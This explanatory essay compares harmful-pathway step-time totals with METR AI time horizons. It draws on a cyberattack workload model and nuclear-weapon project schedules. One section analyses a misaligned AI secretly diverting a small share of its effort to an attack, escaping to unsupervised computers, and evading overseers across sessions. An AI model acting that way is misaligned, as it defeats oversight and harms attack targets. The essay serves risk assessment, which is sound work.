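# Adding Up Step Times in a Harmful Pathway and What the Total Says About AI Feasibility

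## Pathways, steps and three ways of totalling their times

A harmful pathway is a set of steps that must all succeed for a particular harm to occur, along with the dependencies between those steps. An intruder who wants to shut down a company's network must find a way in, gain control of more machines and then do the damage. A state that wants a nuclear weapon must obtain the material, design the device and build it. Analysts break such projects into steps because a step is far easier to study than a whole attack. They can estimate how long a step takes a skilled person and test whether an AI system can complete a harmless version of it.

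A step time is the time a skilled human would need to complete one step of a pathway. The main reason for wanting to combine step times into a single figure is that evaluators now commonly describe an AI system by its time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which they predict the system will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They assembled 170 software and research tasks, timed skilled professionals on most of them, ran AI agents on the same tasks and fitted a curve of success against human time. They were motivated partly by concern about misuse and loss of control. They argued that sufficiently capable systems could develop weapons or copy themselves without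 human help, and many AI developers have promised to choose their safeguards according to what their systems can do.

An evaluator can seemingly compare a pathway's total time with a system's time horizon. If the pathway totals 30 hours and the system's horizon is 12 hours, the system may fall short, depending on how the 30-hour total was calculated.

This section distinguishes three kinds of time. Human working time is the hours people spend on the work. Elapsed time runs from start to finish and includes waiting. AI running time is how long the AI system takes. The horizon uses only human working time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where METR posts its measurements, describes it as a measure of a task's difficulty and adds that AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. A 10-hour step in what follows is therefore one that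 takes a skilled person 10 hours, though an AI system that can do it may need only two or three.

### Six steps, added and scheduled

An abstract pathway with six steps shows how the totals differ. Step A takes 4 hours. Step B takes 10 hours and step C takes 6. Both can begin once A is finished, and neither needs the other. Step D takes 3 hours and needs the results of both B and C. Step E follows D and takes 5 hours, and step F follows E and takes 2 hours. One person works on each step without interruption, so for now each step's labour time equals its elapsed time.

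| Step | Step time (hours) | Must follow | Earliest start (hour) | Earliest finish (hour) | Slack (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | – | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 10 | A | 4 | 14 | 0 |
| C | 6 | A | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| D | 3 | B and C | 14 | 17 | 0 |
| E | 5 | D | 17 | 22 | 0 |
| F | 2 | E | 22 | 24 | 0 |

Adding every step time gives the summed time, 30 hours. This total measures labour, so the order of the steps does not affect it. Project schedulers have long distinguished labour from the calendar time it takes. The *Schedule Assessment Guide*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, sets out the standard practice. Its discussion of labour, *Resources, Effort, and Duration*, gives the example of an activity that needs 16 hours of work however it is staffed. One full-time employee finishes it in two 8-hour days, two employees finish in one day,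 and a single employee at half time needs four days.

Schedulers use the critical path to find the elapsed time of a whole project. GAO's *Ten Best Practices* defines it as the path of longest duration through the sequence of activities, and it sets the earliest possible completion date. The example has two paths. A-C-D-E-F takes 20 hours and A-B-D-E-F takes 24, so the second is the critical path, and the project can't finish before hour 24 unless someone shortens a step on that path. Finishing in 24 hours also requires one person to do C while another does B, since a person working alone would need all 30 hours.

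C has 4 hours of slack, which is how long a step can be delayed without delaying the whole pathway. Slack makes critical paths harder to reason about, because speeding up one step can shift the critical path to another branch. Suppose a new tool cuts B from 10 hours to 5. The summed time falls by 5 hours, to 25, but the critical path falls by only 4, to 20, because C is now slower than B and D has to wait for it.

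A mistake in the steps or their dependencies also affects the two totals differently. Leaving out a step always makes the sum wrong, but it makes the critical path wrong only if the step lies on that path. Without C, the sum drops to 24 hours and the critical path stays at 24; without B, both drop to 20. Overlooking a dependency doesn't change the sum, but it can make the critical path wrong. If C cannot start until B is done, for example, the true critical path is 30 hours, not 24. Auditors meet this problem in ordinary projects, and GAO's *Common Barriers to a Valid Critical Path* lists missing or convoluted logic as one of the barriers. The problem is presumably worse for a harmful pathway, since hardly anyone who has completed one is available to check the diagram.

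Extra labour does not shorten some steps. GAO's example is a satellite test in a vacuum chamber, which takes the same number of days however many engineers watch it. Suppose B is a 10-hour wait of this kind, and an AI system does everything else on the path at three times human speed. The other 14 hours shrink to 4 hours 40 minutes, so the path takes 14 hours 40 minutes. Speeding up the other steps further could never bring the path below 10 hours. B is a bottleneck step, meaning one whose difficulty, low success rate or fixed duration limits the whole pathway. If nobody has to attend while B runs, it adds almost no labour, and an analyst who includes its 10 hours in the labour total has mixed elapsed time with working time.

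### The longest stretch without a human

Neither total so far measures how much an AI system would have to do on its own. The longest single step, B at 10 hours, is the right figure for that if a human can check the result after every step, fix what is wrong and start the next one.

If a human can step in only after A and after D, the system has to complete B, C and D by itself. This might happen because those steps take place inside a network that the attacker cannot contact without exposing the operation, or because the person in charge lacks the knowledge to judge a half-finished result. B and C run in parallel for 10 hours and D takes another 3, so 13 hours elapse, but the work adds up to 10 + 6 + 3 = 19 hours. Those 19 hours are the longest unaided stretch, meaning the longest run of work between two points at which a human can check, decide or take over. The other stretches are shorter,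 at 4 hours for A and 7 for E and F together.

The longest unaided stretch depends on where a person can enter the pathway, even when the step times stay the same and the longest step is still 10 hours. Without the entry point after A, the longest stretch runs from A to D, with 17 hours elapsed and 23 hours of work. Without either entry point, it is the entire pathway, so its 24 elapsed hours equal the critical path and its 30 hours of work equal the summed time. A figure for the longest stretch therefore means little until the analyst has said where a person can enter and whether they could do anything useful there, since someone who can only press "continue" does not shorten the stretch.

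METR's definition of a task helps determine which of these numbers to compare with a time horizon. Its tasks are coherent units of work that nobody could trivially split into independent pieces. METR would therefore treat a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a 1,000-hour task. This is a strong reason not to compare the summed time with a horizon. If the six steps are as separate as those problems, the system faces six tasks, the longest of which takes 10 hours, and the 30-hour sum is not the length of any of them.

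METR's example of a truly long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed. A pathway may be similar. If D can go wrong because of how the system did B, then B, C and D are really one task, even if the diagram shows them separately. One person would need 19 hours to do that task alone, so 19 is the closer match to METR's unit, while 13 is how long two people would take. If each step can be done without knowing how the earlier ones went, 10 is fairer. Reasonable analysts could argue for any of the three, because the choice depends on how much each step relies on that knowledge, which a list of hours doesn't show.

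The choice of measure can determine whether a pathway looks feasible for an AI system. For example, an imaginary system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has a horizon longer than the longest step but shorter than the unaided stretch on either clock, the critical path and the sum.

The horizon is as uncertain as the total. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones, so the imaginary system would have an 80% horizon of 2 or 3 hours, and step B would be far too long for it at that success rate. The horizon also depends heavily on the tasks used to measure it, as the commentator Ramez Naam shows in a November 2026 post, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He reads an 80% horizon of about 4 hours for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview off METR's chart. From data that Google and OpenAI released on their own staff's use of AI, he derives horizons of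 about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI number includes his own upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests, and everyday research work is a poor sample of harmful pathways. Still, a 4-hour horizon covers steps A, D and F in the example, while a 16-minute horizon covers no steps.

A step's time also depends on who does it. When METR gave outside contractors repairs from its own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained that code, and AI performance fitted the contractors' times better. If the 10 hours for B came from a newcomer, an insider might need about half an hour to 2 hours. An analyst who compares insiders' step times with a horizon that METR measured with newcomers will make the pathway look easier than it is.

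Long steps are a further weakness, because few people have been timed doing them. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the suite it introduced in January, and used estimates for the rest. In May it added a notice that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite, and the example's 19, 24 and 30 hours all exceed that limit. METR has since extended the scale, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented new evaluations in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks than METR had used before, and more open-ended work. Models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. If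 that holds for pathways, a human who steps in to decide what to do next may contribute more than the hours saved, because they would be doing the part that AI systems do worst.

These measurements all come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. A physical step in a weapons project can have a usable step time but no measured horizon to compare with it.

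### What retries do to the totals

So far, every step in the example has worked the first time. A retry is another attempt at a step, or at a sequence of steps, after a failure. How it changes the totals depends on when the failure is discovered.

Let p be the chance that one attempt at a step succeeds, and suppose it stays the same however many attempts have already failed. Let N be the expected number of attempts needed to succeed. The worker always makes a first attempt, and if it fails, which has probability 1 − p, the worker should expect to need N more. So N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1/p.

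Suppose B succeeds half the time and a failure is detected as soon as the attempt ends. Each attempt still takes 10 hours, but the expected number of attempts is 2, so B's expected time is 20 hours. The expected summed time rises from 30 hours to 40, and the expected critical path from 24 hours to 34. Substituting B's expected time gives the right critical path only because even a single attempt at B takes longer than C, which runs in parallel. If either of two parallel branches could be the slower one, the expected finish would be later than this substitution gives.

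The effect of a failed attempt on the unaided stretch depends on whether a human steps in. If a human sees the failure and orders the second attempt, the stretch ends there. If humans can step in only after A and after D, the system has to detect the failure and start again itself, and a single failed attempt at B lengthens the stretch from 13 elapsed hours to 23.

Often a failure stays hidden for longer. If B's fault shows only at the end of E, whoever is doing the work must repeat B, D and E, but not C, whose result is still good. Each round now takes 10 + 3 + 5 = 18 hours, and two expected rounds take 36. Adding A and F brings the expected path to 42 hours, and adding C's 6 hours of labour brings the expected sum to 48. B is as likely to fail as before, and the additional 8 hours come from finding the fault late.

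A low success rate can also make a short step the bottleneck. F is the shortest step in the example, at 2 hours. If it works only one time in twenty, and a failure is obvious at once, it takes 20 attempts on average, or 40 hours, which is more than all the other steps combined.

| Case | Expected summed time (hours) | Expected critical path (hours) | Longest single attempt at a step (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
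| Every step works first time | 30 | 24 | 10 |
| B works half the time; failure shows at the end of B | 40 | 34 | 10 |
| B works half the time; failure shows at the end of E | 48 | 42 | 10 |
| F works one time in twenty; failure shows at the end of F | 68 | 62 | 10 |

An expected time is an average, but an attacker with a deadline cares about how much the time can vary. The chance of at least one success in k independent tries is one minus the chance that all k fail, or 1 − (1 − p)^k. If each try at B has a 50% chance of success and failures are obvious at once, two tries give a 75% chance of getting past it, three give 87.5% and four give just under 94%. Anyone who wants to be at least 90% sure of getting past B therefore has to allow 40 hours for four tries, which makes the whole path 54 hours instead of the average 34.

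That formula depends on the tries being independent, and METR's data show why this matters. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks and always failed on another third. On the rest, the outcome varied from run to run. If the agent succeeds half the time on those variable tasks, its average over the whole set is 50%, and the formula gives 87.5% after three tries. The real figure would be 62.5%, and more tries could never raise it above two-thirds, because the agent always fails on a third of the tasks. If B is one of those tasks, its expected time is infinite rather than 20 hours.

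Independence can also fail in the other direction, because people learn from a failed attempt, and a system that keeps a record of what went wrong may do better on its second try. But an attempt that builds on the previous one is much more like METR's debugging example than a fresh start, so the two attempts at B begin to resemble a single 20-hour task. It is therefore hard to assume both that the tries are short and separate and that each one improves on the last. A failed attempt at a harmful step also usually has consequences. A failed intrusion may alert the defender, and a failed production run may use up material that is hard to replace, in which case p falls with each try or the tries run out.

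The summed time measures how much skilled labour a pathway takes, and perhaps how much of it an AI system could save. The critical path gives the earliest finish. The longest unaided stretch comes closest to measuring the autonomy a system would need, given where people can step in. None of the three totals shows the probability of success. If each of the six steps works 90% of the time and nobody gets a second try, the pathway succeeds about 53% of the time. At 50% a step, it succeeds less than 2% of the time, but the totals are still 30, 24 and 13 hours. Including retries in a step's average time still doesn't show the chance of success, since a 10-hour step that fails half the time and a 20-hour step that never fails each add 20 hours.

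## A 10,000-hour labour estimate for a state-level cyberattack

*Modelling large-scale cyber attacks from advanced AI systems with Advanced Persistent Threats* was an early attempt to judge AI systems against a summed time. It came out of the 2023 ERA Fellowship, a mentored research programme, and examines how long an AI system would take to carry out an attack that only states can manage now. Advanced persistent threats are state-linked groups that run the largest hacking operations, often over months or years. The paper uses them as a model for what a misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its operators did not intend, might do. The calculation starts from the hours of skilled human labour in such an attack, which the paper calls the attack workload.

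### Where the hours came from

The main worked case is the SolarWinds attack, which US officials attributed to Russia. The attackers broke into the system that the software company SolarWinds used to build updates for its Orion product, so customers installed the attackers' code with a routine update. The attackers were testing code in October 2019, customers downloaded the infected update in spring 2020, and nobody discovered the operation until that December, 14 months after it began.

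According to Defense One's *Tech exec to Congress* (2021), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate committee that the attack had probably taken "at least a thousand" skilled engineers. Microsoft had estimated how many people must have worked on the engineering steps it could see. The ERA author suspected exaggeration, since executives of breached companies have a reason to make the attacker look formidable, and cut the number to 200. Assuming that they each worked 40 hours a week for an effective eight weeks, the author's total is 200 × 40 × 8 = 64,000 hours.

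The 14 months is the only figure that comes from the record of the attack, and the calculation doesn't use it. The 200 people and the eight weeks are both guesses, and the author defends the number of people only by saying that an order of magnitude is enough. If Smith's thousand engineers worked full time for the same eight weeks, the total would be 320,000 hours. Over all 14 months, or about 60 weeks, 200 people working full time would put in 480,000 hours, and a thousand would put in 2.4 million.

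The working figure of 10,000 hours rests on even less evidence. A group known as APT1 used about 1,000 servers to send commands and disguise where its traffic came from. The author's intuition was that building such a network would take months to years, and at least 10,000 hours of skilled work. The author then used 10,000 hours as a lower bound for a whole attack. That is 10 hours per server, or a year's work for five people at 2,000 hours each. A script written to set up one server would presumably make the rest faster, so the figure could be too high for the servers alone. But it leaves out the malware, the study of the target and everything after the break-in.

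Stuxnet, a worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, gives some support to the larger estimate. The author cites a claim that ten skilled engineers would have needed two to three years to write the software, which is 40,000 to 60,000 hours if each worked 2,000 hours a year. But after a reader pointed out how much programmers differ, the author agreed that a poor team might need hundreds of thousands of hours and an exceptional one only hundreds or thousands, so 10,000 hours may not be a true lower bound.

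### Turning labour into elapsed time

The author converted the workload into elapsed time with the formula T = W/(N × V × F), where W is the workload in hours, N is the number of AI agents, V is their speed relative to a human, and F is the share of their effort that goes into the attack. The author included F to model a system that attacks in secret while doing the job its operators gave it. If it spent a tenth of its actions on the attack, the operators would probably notice the drop in its ordinary work, so most of the examples use 1% or less.

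The author's table applies the formula to a 10,000-hour workload in three cases, and the first result is wrong.

| N | V | F | T as printed (hours) | T from the formula (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.01 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the first case, N × V × F is 10 × 10 × 0.01 = 1, so the attack takes the full 10,000 hours. The printed answer of 100 hours is correct only if F is 1, so the author probably forgot to include F. The author treats an attack as feasible if it takes between 1 and 100 days, and the error moves this attack from outside that range (about 417 days) to inside it (about 4 days).

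In the author's examples, F has the largest effect. For a system still in training, the author supposes 10 agents working at five times human speed, with one action in a thousand going to the attack (F = 0.001). The attack would then take 200,000 hours, or about 23 years. If the same 10 agents escaped to unsupervised computers, F would rise to 1 and the time would fall to 200 hours, a little over 8 days. This is why the author considers escape so significant.

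### Work that agents cannot share

The formula treats the number of agents (N) and their speed (V) as interchangeable. With F at 1, a hundred agents at human speed and one agent at a hundred times human speed both finish 10,000 hours of work in 100 hours. The hundred agents can do this only if they can split the work so that none of them has to wait for another. In a real attack, some steps depend on earlier ones, since an intruder can't explore a network before getting into it or copy files before finding them.

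Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 hours must run in sequence and the other 9,000 divide perfectly. The formula becomes T = (1,000 + 9,000/N)/(V × F). In the second case, with N = 100, V = 5 and F = 0.01, the 9,000 hours shrink to 90 but the 1,000 hours remain. T is then 1,090/0.05 = 21,800 hours, or about two and a half years instead of 12 weeks.

| Agents (N), with V = 5 and F = 0.01 | T if all 10,000 hours divide | T if 100 hours run in sequence | T if 1,000 hours run in sequence |
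|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | 21,800 | 38,000 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 3,980 | 21,800 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 2,198 | 20,180 |

Going from 100 agents to 1,000 cuts the time by 90% if all the work can be divided, but by only 7% if 1,000 hours of it must be done in sequence. Just 100 sequential hours, 1% of the work, nearly double the author's 2,000-hour result. Both sequential figures are illustrations. The ERA estimate can't provide a real figure because it multiplies people by weeks and doesn't list the steps.

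This limit is Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 for computers with many processors. If N workers can share a fraction p of a job and the rest must run in sequence, they finish it 1/((1 − p) + p/N) times as fast as one worker would. With p = 0.9 and 100 workers, the speed-up is about 9.2. As N grows, the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p), which is 10 here. The ERA formula is the special case in which p is 1 and the speed-up is N.

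Faster agents help more than extra agents because V also shortens the sequential work, but it does not shorten the waits. The SolarWinds attackers had to wait for customers to install the update, and the author notes that an attacker might leave malware silent for weeks or months before using it. A critical-path schedule, like the one analysts have drawn up for a first nuclear weapon, can include both the waits and the order of the steps.

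In a well-known 1988 reply to Amdahl, John Gustafson argued that people who get more processors tend to take on bigger jobs. An attacker with 100 agents could likewise give each one its own target. No single attack would end sooner, but 100 would run at once, so N is a fair measure of that attacker's reach.

Amdahl's law also overstates how much time an attacker saves by dividing the work, because it assumes that dividing it creates no extra work. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of 1 to 32 AI agents build web applications and counted the tokens (units of text) that the agents read and wrote. The total kept rising as teams grew, whereas it would have stayed flat if the agents had divided a fixed amount of work perfectly. Use per agent fell until teams reached about eight agents and then rose, so beyond that point doubling the team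 more than doubled the total.

The title refers to *The Mythical Man-Month*, in which Frederick Brooks warned that adding people to a late software project makes it later. One reason is that the number of pairs who might need to communicate is N(N − 1)/2, which is 28 for 8 agents and 4,950 for 100. Wu and colleagues also tried sending most communication through a coordinator. This produced work competitive with that of existing ways of organising agents and used a similar number of tokens, but it took longer. Token counts measure cost rather than speed, and the scaling test used one model on one kind of task, so eight agents isn't a ceiling for a team of attackers. The test does suggest that the ERA formula is too optimistic at N = 100, even for work that can be divided.

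AI agents do worse on some tasks when they work in a team. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations and six sets of tasks. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, the best kind of team scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On planning tasks where each move limits the next, every kind of team scored lower, by 39% to 70%. Teams whose members worked separately, with nobody checking their work, amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a central coordinator.

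Kim and colleagues gave single agents and teams the same computing budget, so each member of a team had less to work with. An attacker who could pay for 100 agents, each with the full budget, would avoid part of that penalty. It's unclear how much of the penalty would remain, but the agents would still have to share what they know through messages, which leave things out.

Dividing by N is also inconsistent with comparing 10,000 hours to a time horizon, because the comparison assumes that the attack is one continuous task. If the work were divided into separate tasks for 100 agents, none would do more than 100 human hours of it.

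### A step the system cannot do

The ERA author assumed that the AI system has roughly a human's skill profile, including the ability to plan and act over long periods, and acknowledged that no such system existed in 2023. The formula needs this assumption because it uses one speed, V, for the whole attack. Without the assumption, each step needs its own speed. A step that takes w hours of human work, and that the system does at speed v, adds w/(N × v × F) to the total, even when the work divides perfectly.

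If 100 agents each spend 1% of their effort on the attack, N × F = 1. If they do 9,900 of the 10,000 hours of work at five times human speed, that part takes 1,980 hours. If they do the last 100 at a twentieth of human speed, those take 2,000 hours, so 1% of the work takes just over half the total time. If the system can't do that last part at all, v is zero for that part and T is infinite, whether the workload is 10,000 hours or 64,000 and however many agents there are.

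The author recognised that skill was a problem. The workload is measured in hours of work by trained hackers, but the imagined system has only general human ability, so the author assumed that some number of ordinary people can replace one hacker. That is plausible for sorting through stolen files, but much less so for finding an unknown flaw in well-defended software, where a thousand untrained people might find nothing. The author also notes that a system with weak social skills that communicates only by text could struggle to recruit an accomplice inside the target, yet under the formula that system would finish on time.

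In METR's recent results, models did worse at tasks that need judgment than at coding, which suggests that real skill profiles are still uneven. An attacker may get around a missing skill, for example by buying a stolen password or by leaving a decision to a person, as the operators did in a 2025 espionage campaign that AI largely carried out. T is then finite again, though the AI system hasn't completed the pathway alone.

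### Cost, staffing and scale

Adding up the step times is the right way to estimate labour. Ten thousand hours is five people working for a year, and 64,000 hours is 32 people. At an assumed $100 an hour, the wages come to $1 million and $6.4 million respectively, which gives a rough idea of who could afford such an attack without AI.

The sum also shows what AI might save. A system that could do every step at five times human speed would need 2,000 agent-hours for the smaller workload. If coordination is free, 10 agents working for 200 hours cost the same as 100 agents working for 20, so neither the number of agents nor the order of the steps affects the total cost. The system would be cheaper than the $1 million team at any price below $500 an agent-hour. Groups with far less money could then afford an attack that only a few states can staff, provided the system can do every step.

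Defenders can also use the total to estimate roughly how many chances they would have to notice something. The author imagines a system that does about five hours' worth of research on its target at a time, stores its notes, deals with its human overseers, then retrieves the notes and continues. A thousand hours of research would take 200 such sessions. If the overseers had an independent 1% chance of spotting each session, they would have about an 87% chance of catching the system before it finished. A hundred hours of research would take only 20 sessions, and the chance of catching it would fall to about 18%.

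## A critical-path schedule for a first nuclear weapon

A schedule includes the order of the steps and the waits between them, which the 10,000-hour estimate left out. *Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon* (Harney, Brown and colleagues, 2006) schedules a state's secret project to build its first small batch of nuclear weapons. The researchers, all at the US Naval Postgraduate School, wanted to give policymakers a quantitative basis for deciding how to slow such a project. They divided it into about 200 tasks, linked by about 600 dependencies, and estimated how long each task would take at a normal pace and at the fastest possible pace.

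In the six-step example, each step had to finish before the next could start. The nuclear schedule also has looser dependencies, such as a task that can begin 8 weeks after another begins. If the earlier task takes 12 weeks and the later one takes 10, both are done after 18 weeks, not 22. A chain can therefore take less time than the sum of its tasks.

The network also includes three alternative routes to the fissile material that makes a nuclear explosion possible. The state has to complete the tasks on only one route, so adding up all 200 tasks would include unnecessary work.

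### Finding the critical path

*Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959) sets out the standard calculation, which Kelley and Walker had developed for engineering projects at the chemical company DuPont. The calculation goes through the network twice.

The forward pass works through the steps in order and finds the earliest time each one can start, which is the earliest time by which all the steps it depends on can be finished. In the six-step example, this gives the earliest starts and finishes in the table, the last of which is hour 24.

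The backward pass starts from that finish and gives the latest time each step can end without delaying the whole project. Each step must end by the earliest deadline for starting any step that depends on it. F must start by hour 22, E by hour 17 and D by hour 14, so both B and C must end by hour 14. C takes 6 hours, so it must start by hour 8. B must start by hour 4, so A must end by then, even though C could wait until hour 8.

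A step's slack is its latest start minus its earliest start, which for C is 8 − 4 = 4 hours. The steps with no slack form the critical path.

Steps in a chain can share their slack. If C were two consecutive 3-hour steps, the calculation would show 4 hours of slack for each. But if the first step used all 4 hours, the second would have none left. Adding up the slack in a list of tasks therefore overstates how much delay a project can absorb.

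### Paying to finish sooner

Crashing a project means shortening its tasks by spending more on them. Harney and colleagues assume that the extra spending rises in a straight line as a task gets shorter, down to a minimum duration that no amount of money can reduce. Let N be a task's normal duration, M its minimum and T the duration the planner chooses. If the task uses b units of a resource at its normal pace and a times as much at its fastest, it uses

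b × [1 + (a − 1) × (N − T)/(N − M)].

For skilled labour, a is set at 1.5. Suppose a task normally takes 24 weeks and 100 person-months of skilled labour, and its minimum duration is 12 weeks. Finishing in 18 weeks takes 125 person-months, and finishing in 12 takes 150. Crashing shortens the critical path but increases total labour, so neither total time nor total labour can substitute for the other.

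Paying to speed up a task makes sense only if the task is critical, and only until another chain becomes just as long. After that, the planner has to shorten both chains to finish sooner. With the base resources, including a budget of $190 million, the project takes 338 weeks, or six and a half years. Doubling every resource cuts this by only 23%, to 260 weeks.

More money doesn't shorten the project beyond that point. In a follow-up by the same team, *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2009), the modeled project took 260 weeks whether the state had $380 million or $480 million. At those budgets, the minimum durations on the critical path determined the finish time, much as the sequential share of the work does in Amdahl's law.

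### Starting with the material

Getting the fissile material is the best-known bottleneck in a nuclear weapons project. Harney and colleagues assumed that the state obtains enough stolen material at the start, but the project still takes 208 weeks, or four years.

Brown and colleagues explain why. When the state makes its own material as fast as it can, the material is ready after about 192 weeks, and about 68 weeks of work remain. But that remaining work depends on other preparations, which take about 140 weeks and normally go on while the state is making the material. The two cases are:

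- **The state makes the material:** the later of 192 and 140 weeks, plus 68, which is 260 weeks.
- **The state already has it:** 140 weeks of other preparation, plus 68, which is 208 weeks.

Removing a 192-week chain therefore saves only 52 weeks, because the 140-week chain then determines when the project finishes. The two papers differ on the baseline, however. Harney and colleagues say that the 208 weeks assume the base resources, in which case the saving is 130 weeks from 338. Brown and colleagues say that the 208 weeks assume a large budget for crashing, in which case the saving is 52 weeks from 260. Their breakdown fits this reading. On either reading, the project still takes 208 weeks, which is most of the original schedule.

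Suppose AI assistance halved the 140 weeks of other preparation and changed nothing else. A state making its own material would still finish in week 260, because it would still have to wait for the material. A state that already had the material would finish after 70 + 68 = 138 weeks, 70 weeks sooner than without the assistance. The time saved therefore depends on whether the state already has the material, as well as on the work the AI system does.

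### Why the sum is so much larger

If 200 tasks averaged 24 weeks each, their durations would add up to 4,800 weeks, or about 92 years. That is about 14 times the 338-week schedule. The 24-week average is only an illustration, but in any project with this many tasks running side by side, the sum of the task durations will be much longer than the schedule.

Purchases can widen the gap between the sum of the step times and the critical path. Suppose a project orders 14 pieces of equipment on the same day, each with a 72-week delivery time. The orders add 14 × 72 = 1,008 weeks to the sum but at most 72 weeks to the critical path, and they add nothing to the path if a parallel chain of steps takes longer than that.

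Those 1,008 weeks don't measure labour either, since the buyer mostly waits. For other tasks, the duration understates the labour, because a 24-week task with 50 people on it takes 50 times as much labour as a 24-week task with one person.

The model's resource limits give a better idea of the labour. They allow up to 26,000 person-months across three grades of worker, but the $190 million budget wouldn't cover that many. If the state spent the whole budget on labour and hired the cheapest workers first, it could afford about 12,400 person-months. That is roughly 2 million hours at 2,000 hours a year, or an average of about 160 people over the 338 weeks. This is an upper limit based on notional wages, since the state also has to buy materials and energy.

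At 40 hours a week, 338 weeks is 13,520 hours. This figure measures the project's duration, so it is not comparable to the 10,000 hours of labor in the cyberattack estimate. An analyst who compared them would wrongly conclude that a nuclear weapon takes about as much effort as a large hack.

### When a delay matters

One task in the nuclear schedule is a purchase with 24 weeks of slack. If another government delays it by 20 weeks, the finish date doesn't change, but a 30-week delay makes the project finish 6 weeks late unless the state building the weapon can make up the time elsewhere. Harney and colleagues note that a version of this task appears on all three routes, so the state can't avoid it by switching routes.

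A long delay to a task with slack can set a project back more than a short delay to a critical one. In a small example from Brown and colleagues, an opponent can delay any one of five critical tasks by 2 weeks, or a non-critical task by 6 weeks. The non-critical task has 2 weeks of slack, so delaying it pushes back the finish by 4 weeks, twice as much as delaying a critical task. Brown and colleagues say military planners typically assumed that critical tasks were the best targets.

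They looked for the combination of delays that would set the full project back the most, assuming that the state sees the delays and responds as well as it can. It may switch routes or pay to speed up other tasks. The model includes only mild, non-military measures, such as embargoes, each of which can delay its task by 4 months to 5 years.

| Tasks delayed | Finish with a $380 million budget (weeks) | Finish with a $480 million budget (weeks) |
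|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 260 |
| 1 | 316 | 312 |
| 2 | 350 | 340 |
| 3 | 352 | 352 |
| 4 | 368 | 368 |

In this table, delaying the equivalent task on all three routes counts as one delay, because the authors assume that the opponent will know which route the state has chosen by the time it matters. The figures for three and four delays are the longest the search found, but slightly longer ones may exist.

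The extra $100 million made no difference to the undisturbed project, but it saves about 10 weeks after two delays. The delays have changed which tasks are critical, and more money can still shorten some of those. A bottleneck therefore depends on the whole schedule at a given moment, and an opponent's actions can move it.

Keeping the delays secret made little difference. If the state did not notice two well-chosen delays and kept to its original plan, it would finish in week 356. According to the paper, if it noticed and adjusted, it would finish in week 348 (slightly earlier than the 350 in the table), only 8 weeks sooner. One type of task, which exists on all three routes, appeared in every best plan the search found. Two delays also set back a state that already had the material, moving its finish from 208 weeks to 244.

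### Why average durations give too early a finish

All of these schedules give each task a single duration, although real durations vary. Using each task's average duration makes the critical path too short wherever branches of uncertain length meet.

Suppose two branches run in parallel, and each independently takes either 4 or 8 weeks with equal probability. The next step can't start until both are done. Both take 4 weeks a quarter of the time, and at least one takes 8 weeks the rest of the time, so the average wait is (¼ × 4) + (¾ × 8) = 7 weeks. A schedule built from each branch's average would show 6 weeks.

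More branches make the error larger. With n independent branches of this kind, the chance that all of them are quick is 1/2ⁿ, and the average finish is 8 − 4/2ⁿ weeks.

| Parallel branches | Finish from average durations (weeks) | True average finish (weeks) | Chance of finishing by week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 25% |
| 4 | 6 | 7.75 | 6.25% |
| 8 | 6 | 7.98 | 0.4% |

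Möhring (2012), in *D. Ray Fulkerson and Project Scheduling*, proves that a project's average finish is never earlier than the finish calculated from average task durations. In any actual run, the project can't finish before the end of the path that looks longest on those averages, and sometimes another path ends later. The average and calculated finishes are equal only if one path is certain to be the longest every time.

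Schedulers have known about this problem almost since they began using these methods. *Application of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation* (Malcolm, Roseboom and colleagues, 1959) describes the Program Evaluation and Review Technique (PERT), which the US Navy developed in the late 1950s to manage its Polaris missile programme. PERT averages an optimistic, a most likely and a pessimistic time for each task, then uses the averages to find the longest path. It allows for uncertainty in each task but leaves out most of the effect of that uncertainty where branches meet.

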